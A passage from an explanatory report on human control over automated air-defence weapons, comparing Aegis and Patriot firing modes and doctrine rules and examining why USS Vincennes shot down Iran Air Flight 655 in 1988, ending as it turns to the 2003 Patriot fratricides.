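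The textbook formula also leaves out several things that a crew would care about. It uses every interceptor, since another shot always helps a little, and keeps none for the next raid. It also treats all the shots as simultaneous. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of a kill, firing two at once destroys the target 91 per cent of the time and always uses two interceptors. If there is time to see the result of the first shot, firing the second only after a miss gives the same 91 per cent chance but uses an average of 1.3 interceptors. The formula also assumes that misses are independent, which is false when both interceptors are following the same bad track.

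More importantly for human control, the formula assumes that every target is hostile. A simple extension shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that the object is friendly and F the harm done by destroying a friendly aircraft. Firing then reduces expected harm only if

(1 − q) V > q F

In the earlier example, about 60 per cent of the aircraft that did not answer IFF were friendly. With q at 0.6, a shot is worthwhile only if letting a hostile aircraft through would be at least one and a half times as bad as killing a friendly one. A system that reduces identification to a single word, "hostile" or "unknown", before it assigns weapons discards this probability and so cannot make the comparison.

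This account relies on open literature, which does not include the methods Aegis and Patriot use to rank and assign targets. The U.S. Army's older manuals give only an outline. *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) says that the battery arranges targets in priority order and then selects and launches missiles. It lists six possible identities: unknown, hostile and four kinds of friend (friend, true friend, assumed friend and special friend). For Patriot units working with Hawk, an older air defence missile, the 1997 manual advises commanders to train their tactical directors to prefer Hawk, because Patriot missiles were scarcer, more expensive and needed against ballistic missiles.

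### What each mode leaves to the crew

Patriot has separate settings for identification and firing. The crew can have the computer identify tracks or do it themselves, and can choose semi-automatic or automatic engagement. In 1987 the unit's standing procedures determined which engagement mode the crew used.

Aegis has a manual setting, in which the crew works through each engagement itself, and a set of "doctrines" that automate parts of the work. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes three doctrines for identification. One sends IFF queries within a chosen area, one assigns identities, and one removes tracks from the display when they match the criteria for false tracks, such as weather. For firing, *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) lists Semi-Auto, Auto SM and Auto-Special. Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, watched instructors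 demonstrate all of them in a simulator at the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia.

| Setting | What the machine does | What a person must do | How a person can stop a shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, manual identification | Shows the track's position, speed, IFF result and emissions | Decide whose object it is | Correct the identity before launch |
| Patriot, automatic identification | Assigns an identity from the same evidence | Nothing, though the operator can question the result | Catch a wrong identity before launch |
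| Patriot, semi-automatic firing | Finds and ranks the threats | Select the target and order the launch | Withhold the order, or abort the missile in flight |
| Patriot, automatic firing | Selects targets and launches at those that meet its criteria | Nothing | Halt the engagement, keep the launchers on standby, or abort in flight |
| Aegis, identification doctrines | Query, identify or remove tracks, depending on which doctrines are active | Activate them beforehand | Correct the identity or switch the doctrine off |
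| Aegis, Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Complete it, enable the launchers and fire | Withhold the order, disable the launchers, or abort in flight |
| Aegis, Auto SM | Does more of the work and alerts the crew to threats | Enable the launchers and fire | The same |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that meet the conditions | Activate the doctrine and enable the launchers beforehand, then nothing | Halt the engagement, disable the launchers, or abort in flight |

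Kahn and colleagues omit Semi-Auto from their comparison of the two systems, and neither account explains exactly which steps Auto SM adds to Semi-Auto. In both accounts, a person must act before a missile leaves the ship under Auto SM, despite its name, but not under Auto-Special.

Patriot's identification and firing settings can combine in ways that are easy to misjudge. If both are automatic, nobody has to do anything between detection and launch. If identification is manual and firing is automatic, a person has to identify the track, but labelling it hostile may be enough to launch a missile. An operator who thinks of identification as a preliminary step could launch one unintentionally. In 2003 a Patriot officer made a similar mistake with an order about launchers.

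In semi-automatic mode, the operator's order to fire is the last step a person must take, and several automatic steps follow. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter in a handbook from 2000, says the battery's computer sends a launch command to the chosen launcher by radio or fibre-optic cable. The missile tests itself during the countdown, and a fault at any stage prevents the motor from igniting. After launch, the radar finds the missile and opens a two-way data link with it. For the older Patriot missiles, this link carries the missile's data on the target down to the computer and steering commands back up. The self-test checks only for faults in the missile, so a false track or a mistaken identification would not stop the countdown.

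Aegis also has a Fire Inhibit Switch, which controls all the launchers together. It takes a key, usually held by the tactical action officer. When the key is turned to red or removed, no current can reach the missiles' motors, whatever the computer orders. In the demonstration Scharre watched, the key stayed at red even after the crew activated Auto-Special. When the officer turned it to green, the missiles launched within what Scharre called "a handful of heartbeats", and the officer immediately turned it back to red. The crew also showed that they could destroy a missile after launch by pressing a button, which took a few seconds.

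The key reliably prevents an unwanted first shot. It seems less useful for stopping one bad shot in the middle of a raid, because turning it to red stops the ship's launchers from firing at any target. An officer facing eight real missiles and one doubtful track would have to stop the shot at the doubtful track some other way.

In Scharre's rough timings, the manual engagement took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut this by more than half. In the earlier example of a missile appearing over the horizon, the ship had 37 seconds to launch its first interceptor. If the manual procedure took 45 seconds, the ship would launch too late, whereas Semi-Auto would leave it about 15 seconds to spare. But the sailors in the simulator knew that a target was coming and did not have to wonder whether it was friendly. A crew with real doubts about a target would spend some, and perhaps all, of those 15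 seconds resolving them.

### An Aegis rule, followed through

A doctrine statement is a rule of the form "if a track meets these conditions, do this". These rules control the radar, the command and decision computers and the weapons control computers, according to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving commander, lists the track features that the rules can test: position, movement, identity, IFF response, and whether the track is in the air, on the surface or underwater.

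Real doctrine statements are secret, but an invented one might read as follows in plain words:

*If an air track is on a bearing between 040 and 110 degrees, within 30 kilometres and below 300 metres, is approaching faster than 200 metres per second, will pass within 2 kilometres of the ship, has no friendly identity and has not answered a military IFF query, engage it under Auto-Special.*

Suppose an anti-ship missile comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away, flying at 290 metres per second. The radar has received only a few echoes, so the first estimates of the missile's height and course are poor, but they improve over the next six seconds. The table also includes a friendly fighter with a failed transponder, returning to its carrier from the same direction.

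| Condition | Missile, first estimate | Missile, six seconds later | Friendly fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing 040 to 110 | 070 | 070 | 085 |
| Within 30 km | 25 km | 23 km | 20 km |
| Below 300 m | 350 m (fails) | 60 m | 240 m |
| Faster than 200 m/s | 290 m/s | 290 m/s | 206 m/s |
| Passing within 2 km | 3.5 km (fails) | 0.6 km | 1 km |
| No friendly identity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
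| No military IFF reply | None | None | None |
| Result | No action | Engage | Engage |

At first the missile fails two conditions, so the system does nothing. After six seconds it meets them all, and the computer calculates an intercept. If the key is at green, an interceptor might launch three seconds later. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 metres per second, the interceptor would take about 21 seconds to reach the missile, 16 kilometres from the ship. An officer who wanted to stop this engagement would have about three seconds before launch and 21 seconds after it.

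The fighter also meets every condition, so the computer would treat it the same way. The computer applies the rule correctly in both cases, but the rule is faulty. The crew could have found the fault before the ship sailed by asking how a fighter returning to the carrier would appear on radar.

The problem is harder to correct than to find, because each fix has a drawback. Raising the minimum speed to 250 metres per second would spare the fighter, but a cruise missile flying at 240 would no longer trigger automatic fire, and the crew would have to deal with it by hand. Lowering the height limit to 100 metres would also spare the fighter, but it would mean waiting longer for a good height estimate on a real missile. Excluding the route that fighters use would leave a gap that an attacker might discover. The best choice depends on how often friendly aircraft use that airspace and which missiles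 the enemy has there, both of which a crew can research in advance.

Scharre describes a process that starts months before a deployment, when a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts doctrine for the threats they expect and the captain approves it. On arrival, the crew turns the key to red and tests the doctrine against real traffic to see whether anything in the area would trigger a shot. Only the captain can activate the doctrine, unless he or she has delegated this in writing to the tactical action officer. Activating prepared doctrine takes seconds. Montgomery adds that crews should revise their doctrine when a ship moves to a new region, because the threats there come from different places.

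These tests cover only the aircraft that happen to fly past. A week of watching would confirm that airliners don't trigger the rule, but might not include a fighter whose transponder isn't working.

Rules can also combine badly. Suppose one rule labels any low-flying aircraft that approaches without an IFF reply as hostile, so that the crew will notice it. Another makes the system fire automatically at hostile aircraft within 30 kilometres. Whoever wrote the first may have expected a person to check the label, while whoever wrote the second may have assumed that someone already had. Together, the rules make the system fire at any low-flying aircraft that comes within 30 kilometres with a broken transponder. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and larger combinations are also possible. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Dahlgren centre, told Scharre that crews test how their rules overlap. But Montgomery,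 who interviewed operators from Aegis ships, attributes much of their distrust of the system to ordinary radar errors and a poor understanding of how the rules interact. The interviews were few and informal, but they suggest that writing the rules does not guarantee that a crew can predict what they will do.

The doctrine that removes false tracks could also take a real object, perhaps a small, slow drone, off the display if its criteria are too broad. The crew would then have nothing on the screen to prompt them to look for it.

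### Where Patriot's automatic mode came from

Hawley worked on development studies for Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in 1984, and found the two firing modes so different that they hardly seemed to belong to the same system. Semi-automatic mode was a recognisable step from Hawk that gave the crew somewhat more help. Automatic mode had no such predecessor among battlefield air defences. When Hawley asked an engineer at the main contractor where its engagement logic had come from, the engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard.

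In the 1970s the United States briefly operated Safeguard, a system for shooting down intercontinental missiles with nuclear-armed interceptors. Once a person had given permission to begin, the computer conducted most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for defence against a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to hit by mistake. There was also almost no time to act, and an incoming warhead that got through could destroy a city.

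Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft, airliners, clutter and enemy aircraft can all be present. Hawley's early studies found its engagement logic too "brittle" for conventional air threats because it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations, so the Army's first instructions told crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley says the mode was kept because it was already available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Crews first used it in combat against Scuds in 1991, when semi-automatic mode could not handle the speed and complexity of the engagements. Army guidance from 2002, cited by Kahn and colleagues, made automatic mode the default.

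Hawley's main objection is that automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points", by which Hawley means places where an operator can change how the computer will act without taking over the whole job. A Patriot crew could switch the mode on or off and could halt an engagement once it had started, but had little influence over how the computer made decisions in between. By contrast, the captain could adjust any of the seven conditions in the invented Aegis statement.

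The evidence for the Safeguard connection is one engineer's remark, as Hawley remembered it decades later. The argument does not depend on that connection, since logic written specially for Patriot could have been equally inflexible. "All-or-none" is also somewhat too strong, because Hawley mentions that batteries in 2003 were in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which implies that crews could at least limit automatic fire to one class of target. This limit would be valuable if the software always classified targets correctly, but it does not protect a friendly aircraft that the software has classified as a missile, or one near a false missile track.

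According to the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, operators in automatic mode mainly monitor but can override the mode to engage targets themselves. That passage describes overriding as a way to add a shot and does not mention changing the criteria the computer uses to choose its own shots.

### Deciding beforehand or shot by shot

Both systems use rules written in advance, and Scharre argues that the important difference is who wrote them. Patriot's designers and testers fixed its rules years before the 2003 war, and the operators who relied on them may not have understood the intentions behind them. An Aegis captain approves rules for a particular ship, region and mission. In Scharre's view, the captain uses Aegis automation to carry out their own intent, while Patriot's automation largely replaced the operators' judgement with the designers'.

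I find the contrast persuasive, but although a captain can decide that the ship will fire at low, fast, silent objects from the east, he or she has no part in designing the filter that estimates their height or the software that assigns an IFF reply to a track. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service. This fits Patriot as Hawley describes it. It fits Aegis less well, because the crew keeps rewriting some of the conditions, but it does apply to everything those conditions rely on, including the filter and the IFF software.

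Galluch told Scharre that the aim is always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon", even under Auto-Special. This is true in the limited sense that the captain has consciously decided to fire at anything matching a description. The computer then determines whether a particular object matches it, and no person makes a decision about that object. This hardly matters if the description is good and the track is accurate, but if either is wrong, the captain may have authorised a shot that no person would have approved on seeing the evidence.

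An operator who approves each shot can use information that nobody anticipated when writing the rules, such as a pilot's radio call or a warning from another ship. Someone who writes a rule in advance has far more time to think, but has to foresee the circumstances. A mistaken approval usually leads to one mistaken shot, whereas a mistaken rule applies to every object that fits it, so the system can repeat the error until somebody notices and switches the rule off.

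The case for automation is stronger when there are more attackers. Galluch considered manual control good enough against one or two missiles. But an Aegis watch has only ten or twelve people, who may also be controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and shooting at small boats. Ships therefore prepare separate doctrine for "saturation", when more threats arrive than the crew can assess, and can activate all of it with one button. Hawley also accepts a high level of automation against large salvos of ballistic missiles, and warns that operators who trust the system too little can interfere with it. Sanders (2009), in a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, argued that responses to ballistic missiles must be nearly automatic to work. The disagreement over automation is mostly about aircraft and attacks that come without warning.

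Montgomery argues for more automation in that last situation. The paper opens with an invented attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The crew is on a peacetime patrol, with the launch key off and Aegis set to require permission. Supersonic missiles hit the ship before its interceptors can stop them. Montgomery concludes that relying on a person to compensate for a distrusted machine becomes more dangerous as missiles get faster.

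The scenario shows that requiring approval for each shot can fail because it takes too long, but since Montgomery chose the timings, it cannot show how likely this is. It also leaves out the risk of automatic fire on other days. Galluch had sailed the Gulf for months at a time with no weapons doctrine active, because the ship was surrounded by traffic that posed no threat. If automatic fire had been on throughout, the rules would have had to classify every passing aircraft correctly. A captain who expects one surprise attack in a thousand days at sea has to weigh the benefit of automatic fire on that day against the risk of error on the other 999, and the answer could change with the region, the season or the week's intelligence.

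Rules avoid much of this conflict when they cover only objects that almost nothing friendly resembles. A supersonic object just above the waves and heading for the ship is very unlikely to be an airliner, so firing on it automatically carries little risk of a mistaken shot and saves the most time. Slower and higher tracks can resemble ordinary traffic, but they usually leave a person longer to check. Scharre reports that Aegis lets a captain treat the two differently, with Auto-Special for cruise missiles and Auto SM for aircraft. Hawley found that Patriot lacked this kind of choice.

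### Machine learning

The 1987 Patriot and the first Aegis ships ranked targets and fired automatically using rules that programmers or crews had written. None of the methods described so far needs machine learning, in which software derives its own criteria from examples.

There is little public information from 2025 and 2026 about machine learning in these systems, and what exists concerns a stage before the recommendation to fire. In the clearest fielded example, which Watermolen reported in 2025, the Navy uses machine learning to help separate real objects from clutter. This can affect recommendations indirectly, because the system never ranks an object that the filter rejects and may give a high rank to one that it wrongly accepts. Neither this example nor the recent trials of IBCS, which tested whether sensors and launchers could work together over a network, shows that a learned model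 ranks threats, assigns interceptors or proposes shots in either system. The services could be testing learned recommendations in classified programmes, but outsiders have no way to know.

Replacing doctrine statements with a learned model would matter for control because a crew can read a doctrine statement. An officer who sees "faster than 200 metres per second" can ask whether the rule would also select returning friendly fighters, and change the number. A learned model might combine hundreds of features of a track into one score, so the crew would find it harder to anticipate its errors by inspecting it. They could still run it with the launch key at red and watch what it selected, but this would test it only on the traffic that happened to be there. Developers would have few real attacks to train it on and would rely heavily on simulated ones, so its performance would depend on how well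 the simulation reproduced rare cases such as a damaged friendly aircraft.

ARI treats brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to deception as design problems that operators cannot be expected to correct. It proposes that the Pentagon certify such systems before awarding a contract, so that officials and Congress can examine the design choices while there is still time to change them. If a machine-learning model recommends when to fire, one useful requirement would be a list of the friendly and civilian aircraft it wrongly marked as targets in testing, and the conditions in which each error happened. A captain could then restrict automatic fire in those conditions, even without understanding how the model produces its recommendations.

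## Why did USS Vincennes shoot down an airliner in 1988?

On 3 July 1988 Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran for Dubai. About seven minutes later, two missiles from USS Vincennes hit it over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Twenty-five minutes after that, the ship's crew reported shooting down an F-14 fighter.

The main source on the shootdown is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), often called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. Tapes from Vincennes recorded the aircraft's track and many of the operators' button presses, so his team could compare the crew's memories with the data on their consoles. Two superiors, General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the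 Joint Chiefs of Staff, added endorsements, in which they disagreed on some points. The crew worked in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each) and feet, and one explanation of their mistake depends on those units.

### A gunfight beneath an airway

The US Navy was escorting oil tankers through the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors. Afterwards the Navy told its captains they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that also served airliners, and intelligence officers warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

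On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the strait. Vincennes went north to investigate, and at 06:15 GMT its helicopter crew reported that the boats had fired at them. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats at high speed and, with permission from headquarters, opened fire at 06:43. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. Its route followed a 20-mile-wide airway that passed over Vincennes. The control tower did not warn the pilot about the fighting.

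Three minutes into the flight, a shell jammed in the cruiser's forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its other gun, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre. Captain Will Rogers kept his display on the boats and relied on a senior officer to follow the aircraft.

By then an operator had already labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, because the American headquarters in the Gulf had ordered crews to mark every track originating in Iran that way. The label did not authorise the crew to fire, because the rules of engagement required positive identification unless an aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. But it meant the crew began by looking for reasons not to treat the aircraft as an enemy. Crist later said he would have the instruction corrected.

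### From take-off to impact

| Time (GMT) | Distance | Recorded height | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 ft | The SPY radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:49 | 40 miles | 4,000 ft | First warning, on the military emergency frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | First warning on the civil emergency frequency; the identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 ft | Vincennes proposes to fire at 20 miles; headquarters agrees but tells the ship to warn the aircraft first |
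| 06:52 | 20 miles | about 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 ft | The frigate USS Sides gives the last civil warning; reports of a descent follow |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 miles | about 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 ft | The missiles hit |

Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. At 06:51 an officer stood up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, but nobody followed up the suggestion.

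The aircraft's failure to answer warnings counted heavily against it. The ships sent five warnings on the military frequency, although the force had briefed its crews that commercial aircraft would not answer there. They sent four more on the civil frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to it, because a crew climbing out of Bandar Abbas had to talk to two sets of controllers. The warnings also described the aircraft mainly by course, speed and position, so a pilot who heard one might not have realised it was meant for him.

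The ships' crews had learned from experience to expect fighters. In the month before the shootdown they issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But crews challenged only aircraft that already concerned them, so these figures did not measure overall air traffic. Ten airline flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas on 3 July, whereas F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day from there. However, the airliner's delayed departure time also fitted an F-14 patrol, since three of the previous four had begun at about the same time, 07:00.

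### How the airliner became an F-14

Several of the crew remembered hearing "F-14" on the internal voice circuits soon after the airliner took off, and investigators never established who said it first. The identification supervisor firmly identified the aircraft as an F-14 at about 06:50. His IFF panel had shown a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

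Flight 655 was not sending that code. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode 2, and the ship's main computers received only 6760, a code in the mode that civil and military aircraft share. Fogarty traced the error to how the supervisor's panel worked. It showed only replies from inside a range gate, which the operator had to move by hand to keep it on the aircraft.

The supervisor selected the track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved towards the ship, but the gate, the area from which the panel accepted IFF replies, stayed near the airfield. By 06:50 the airliner was 13 miles closer to the ship than the runway was. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered the query, and the weather that morning was carrying radio signals unusually far along the surface. This is a reconstruction, and nobody has established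 which aircraft replied. It explains why the code appeared on the panel but not in the computers' track file, because the computers matched each reply to a track, whereas the panel displayed whatever came through the gate.

The crew had a chance to catch the mistake when the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped manage the air picture, queried the aircraft again and received only a code in the mode that military and civilian aircraft share. This didn't rule out a military aircraft, because Iranian military aircraft had used every IFF mode except the encrypted ones and sometimes flew along airways. But it removed the main positive evidence for an F-14. By then another operator had typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screen, which displayed the crew's conclusions alongside radar measurements.

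### A climb reported as a descent

Crowe called the misreading of the aircraft's height "by far the most puzzling mistake". The aircraft never descended before the missiles hit it. The radar and the aircraft's transponder both showed a steady climb, and witnesses aboard Sides also remembered one, but several of the Vincennes crew remembered a descent.

| Operator | Height remembered | Height recorded |
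|---|---|---|
| Operator giving military-frequency warnings | 12,000 ft at 25 miles | 8,400 ft |
| Tactical information coordinator | 11,000 ft at 15 miles | 11,000 ft |
| Air intercept controller | 7,700 ft at 15 miles | 11,000 ft |
| Identification supervisor | 7,800 ft and descending, shortly before launch | About 12,000 ft and climbing |
| Tactical information coordinator | 10,000 ft at 10 miles, descending | 12,950 ft |
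| Operator giving military-frequency warnings | 7,800 ft at 10 miles | 12,950 ft |

Fogarty found that the altitudes reported to Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting that the aircraft was descending, using every break on the voice circuit and eventually shouting. Crist could find no logical explanation for this, since the coordinator's console would have shown the aircraft climbing.

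One of Fogarty's suggestions is that the coordinator may have called out distances that others heard as heights, or may have confused the two figures himself. This fits the numbers well, because between 12 and 9 miles the aircraft was at roughly 12,000 to 13,000 feet, so a distance in miles could pass for a height in thousands of feet. Crist also gives the reported rate of descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate that mistaking miles for thousands of feet would produce.

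This does not explain why several people remembered 7,800 feet. The recorded height passed through 7,800 feet about 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as the wreckage fell, and Fogarty concluded that one controller had remembered that reading. A message from Vincennes later that day also gave the aircraft's height as 7,800 feet and descending, and its speed as 445 knots. The investigators did not begin interviewing the crew until 6 July, so some witnesses may have remembered the message or each other's accounts instead of what they saw on their screens.

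Fogarty also consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people expecting an attack may unconsciously change the evidence to fit their expectation. This is plausible, particularly for the coordinator, who had no doubt that the aircraft was an F-14. But the specialists arrived after the formal hearings had ended, and they offered no test that could distinguish scenario fulfilment from a simple misreading or mishearing.

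### Did a reused track number cause it?

Rogers later proposed another explanation, which Dotterway developed in his Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992). It concerns Link 11, the data network through which the ships exchanged tracks. Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, while Sides reported it as 4131. The computers aboard Vincennes matched the two tracks to the same aircraft and kept the number 4131, without alerting the crew to the change.

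The number 4474 was then free for reuse. A destroyer gave it to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and the British ship HMS Manchester passed that track into the network Vincennes was using. Rogers said that when the airliner was about 20 miles away, he asked what 4474 was doing. According to Rogers, someone typed the old number into a console and read out the A-6's speed and height, and he heard that the approaching aircraft was fast and descending.

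The tapes support part of this account. Manchester transmitted the reused number at 06:51. During the next minute, an operator at a fire-control console called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. These figures resemble some of the crew's mistaken memories. One operator recalled the airliner at 12,000 feet when it was at 8,400, and two others recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots when it was doing about 380. The mix-up could also have suggested a descent, even if nobody took another reading from the A-6. An operator who heard 11,900 feet and then saw the airliner's true height of about 10,000 might have thought it had dropped nearly 2,000 feet.

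Fogarty had ruled out a confusion of tracks because no two aircraft had shared track number 4131, but this leaves Rogers's point about 4474 unanswered.

The timing is a more serious problem for the theory. The A-6's track had left the ship's system by about 06:53:45, 40 seconds after the operator called it up. The false reports to Rogers of a descent began at around that moment, and the largest errors, of 5,000 to 7,000 feet, came afterwards. The investigators could not recover what Rogers and his two senior officers had called up on their consoles, so the tapes do not rule out another mistaken reading before the track disappeared.

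Dotterway compared 18 remembered heights with the recorded ones and concluded that the crew had confused two aircraft, but the statistics do not establish this. In the recorded data, the correlation between height and distance was −0.997 without the A-6 reading and −0.293 with it. A correlation near −1 means that height rose almost in a straight line as distance fell, so the result shows that the odd reading came from a different aircraft, which nobody disputes. It does not show that the crew took their later reports from the A-6. The reused number may have helped to start the belief that the airliner was descending, but it does not explain why reports of a descent continued after the A-6 had disappeared from the system.

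### Who fired the missiles?

Fogarty's released account does not name the missile-firing mode, but the human actions it describes rule out Aegis having fired by itself. The crew of Vincennes got agreement from headquarters before firing. An operator repeatedly requested a fire-control radar for the target, and the ship's air warfare coordinator pressed buttons to assign a weapon and engage. Rogers turned the firing key. The missile system supervisor then asked the coordinator to confirm the order aloud, and pressed "firing authorize". The first missile left 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key.

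The coordinator, who had not completed the formal qualification for the post, had trouble with the procedure. The tapes show that he pressed "assign" and "engage" several times, and the computer responded with "select weapon". The word "auto" in the investigation refers to a last-resort gun, which the crew had set to "hold fire". The gun played no part in the shootdown, so the word is not evidence of automatic fire.

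This was in-the-loop control with several people in the loop, but almost all of them were checking the firing procedure rather than the target's identity. For example, the missile supervisor asked for confirmation that the coordinator had given the order, and even a correct answer could not reveal that the supposed F-14 was an airliner.

### What Aegis knew about the aircraft

According to Crowe's endorsement, "AEGIS was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. People had assigned the track's identities in the system, first "assumed enemy" and then F-14. The endorsement contradicts a common account in which Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overruled it.

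The computers correctly showed an aircraft climbing steadily at 380 knots, an ordinary speed for an airliner, and transmitting 6760, a code that airliners use. Fogarty concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the computers' information. But someone would still have had to interpret that information, and a fighter could also climb at that speed and transmit that code.

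### Sound data, poor display

Fogarty and Crowe both found that Aegis had worked as designed, and the case for human error is strong. The correct height was available on the ship's consoles. Rogers had assigned his most trusted air defence officer to watch the aircraft, and Crist noted a glance at the display directly in front of that officer would have shown it climbing. Instead, the officer accepted the coordinator's reports and passed them to Rogers. The assignment had also reduced the ship's regular air warfare coordinator largely to a console operator, which removed a second check on the information reaching the captain.

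But the design made these mistakes easier to make and harder to notice. The senior officers' large screens could not show height as it changed, so to see whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to look down at a small display, remember the number and look again. The large screen drew the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, so an airliner about three miles from its centre could appear to have left its route. Rogers counted this against the aircraft because he had seen other airliners keep to the centreline. The IFF panel did not automatically move its gate to follow the selected aircraft, so the two could drift apart.

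Crowe defended the system but recommended better displays. After visiting a mock-up, he wrote that the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. Fogarty asked the Navy to make the IFF gate follow the selected track. The Navy later funded research into decision aids for crews in similar situations.

The finding that Aegis worked as designed therefore does not rule out a design fault. The display seems most responsible for the IFF mistake, because the panel showed a genuine reply beside the wrong aircraft and the operator had to notice the mismatch. It explains less well why the coordinator started reporting a descent with the correct altitude in front of him. But it helps explain why his mistake went uncorrected for the critical 20 to 30 seconds, since the room was noisy and the senior officers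 could not see the altitude on their shared screen.

### The captain's defenders and critics

Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct, and Crowe wrote that Rogers had no other prudent course given what he believed. During a gunfight, an aircraft was approaching the ship from an airfield used by fighters and was not answering. Iran had air-launched missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, and the ship's own missiles became less effective inside 10 miles. If Rogers had waited for certainty, Americans could have died. Crist had imposed an administrative censure on one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered it withdrawn, according to the copy released by the U.S. Department of Defense.

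Much of the evidence in this defence fitted an ordinary airliner equally well. Any flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai would leave that airfield, approach a ship beneath the airway and emit no fighter radar, and it might not hear the warnings. The reported F-14 code and descent did point towards an attacker, but both were false. Crowe thought neither error had decided the outcome, because Rogers would have had to treat an "assumed hostile" aircraft in much the same way without them. Crist thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, better information about the aircraft's height might not have saved it, and the decision to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy matters much more.

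The captain of USS Sides heard Vincennes report an F-14 but judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship, partly because of its course and because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a regular airline flight and telling their tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing them. Sides was about 18 miles away and not in the gunfight, so its crew had an easier decision. Even so, their reactions show that people who received the F-14 report could doubt that an attack was coming.

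Some critics think Rogers should not have been in that position. David Carlson, who commanded Sides, wrote in the naval magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that Vincennes already had a reputation for aggressiveness. In *Newsweek* in 1992, the journalists John Barry and Roger Charles accused the Navy of concealing the ship's position. The version of the investigation published in 1988 had blanked out the finding that Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight. A fuller release later restored this finding.

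The first public statements had also given critics reason for distrust. In *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the Los Angeles Times compared Crowe's early account with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its air corridor and with electronic signs of an F-14. Fogarty found that it was climbing, at a lower speed, inside the corridor and without a military transponder signal.

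The rules of engagement allowed a ship to pursue attackers into Iranian waters if they still posed an imminent threat. Rogers said that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards his ships, and headquarters gave permission to fire after he reported that they were still approaching. His critics dispute whether boats that an American cruiser was chasing posed such a threat. The restored finding does not settle that question or establish when the ship crossed the boundary. But the pursuit brought Vincennes close to a busy airfield and left its captain watching the gunboats while others monitored aircraft. Crowe blamed "geography" for the short warning time, although American commanders had some choice about how close the ship went.

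## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003?

In both Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the mistakes began in the system's own tracks, whereas aboard Vincennes the computers tracked the airliner correctly and the crew misread it. On 23 March, local time, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and a battery shot the aircraft down. On 2 April the software displayed an Iraqi ballistic missile that did not exist while two US Navy F/A-18s were flying in the area, and Patriot fire destroyed one of them. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. Between them, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet.

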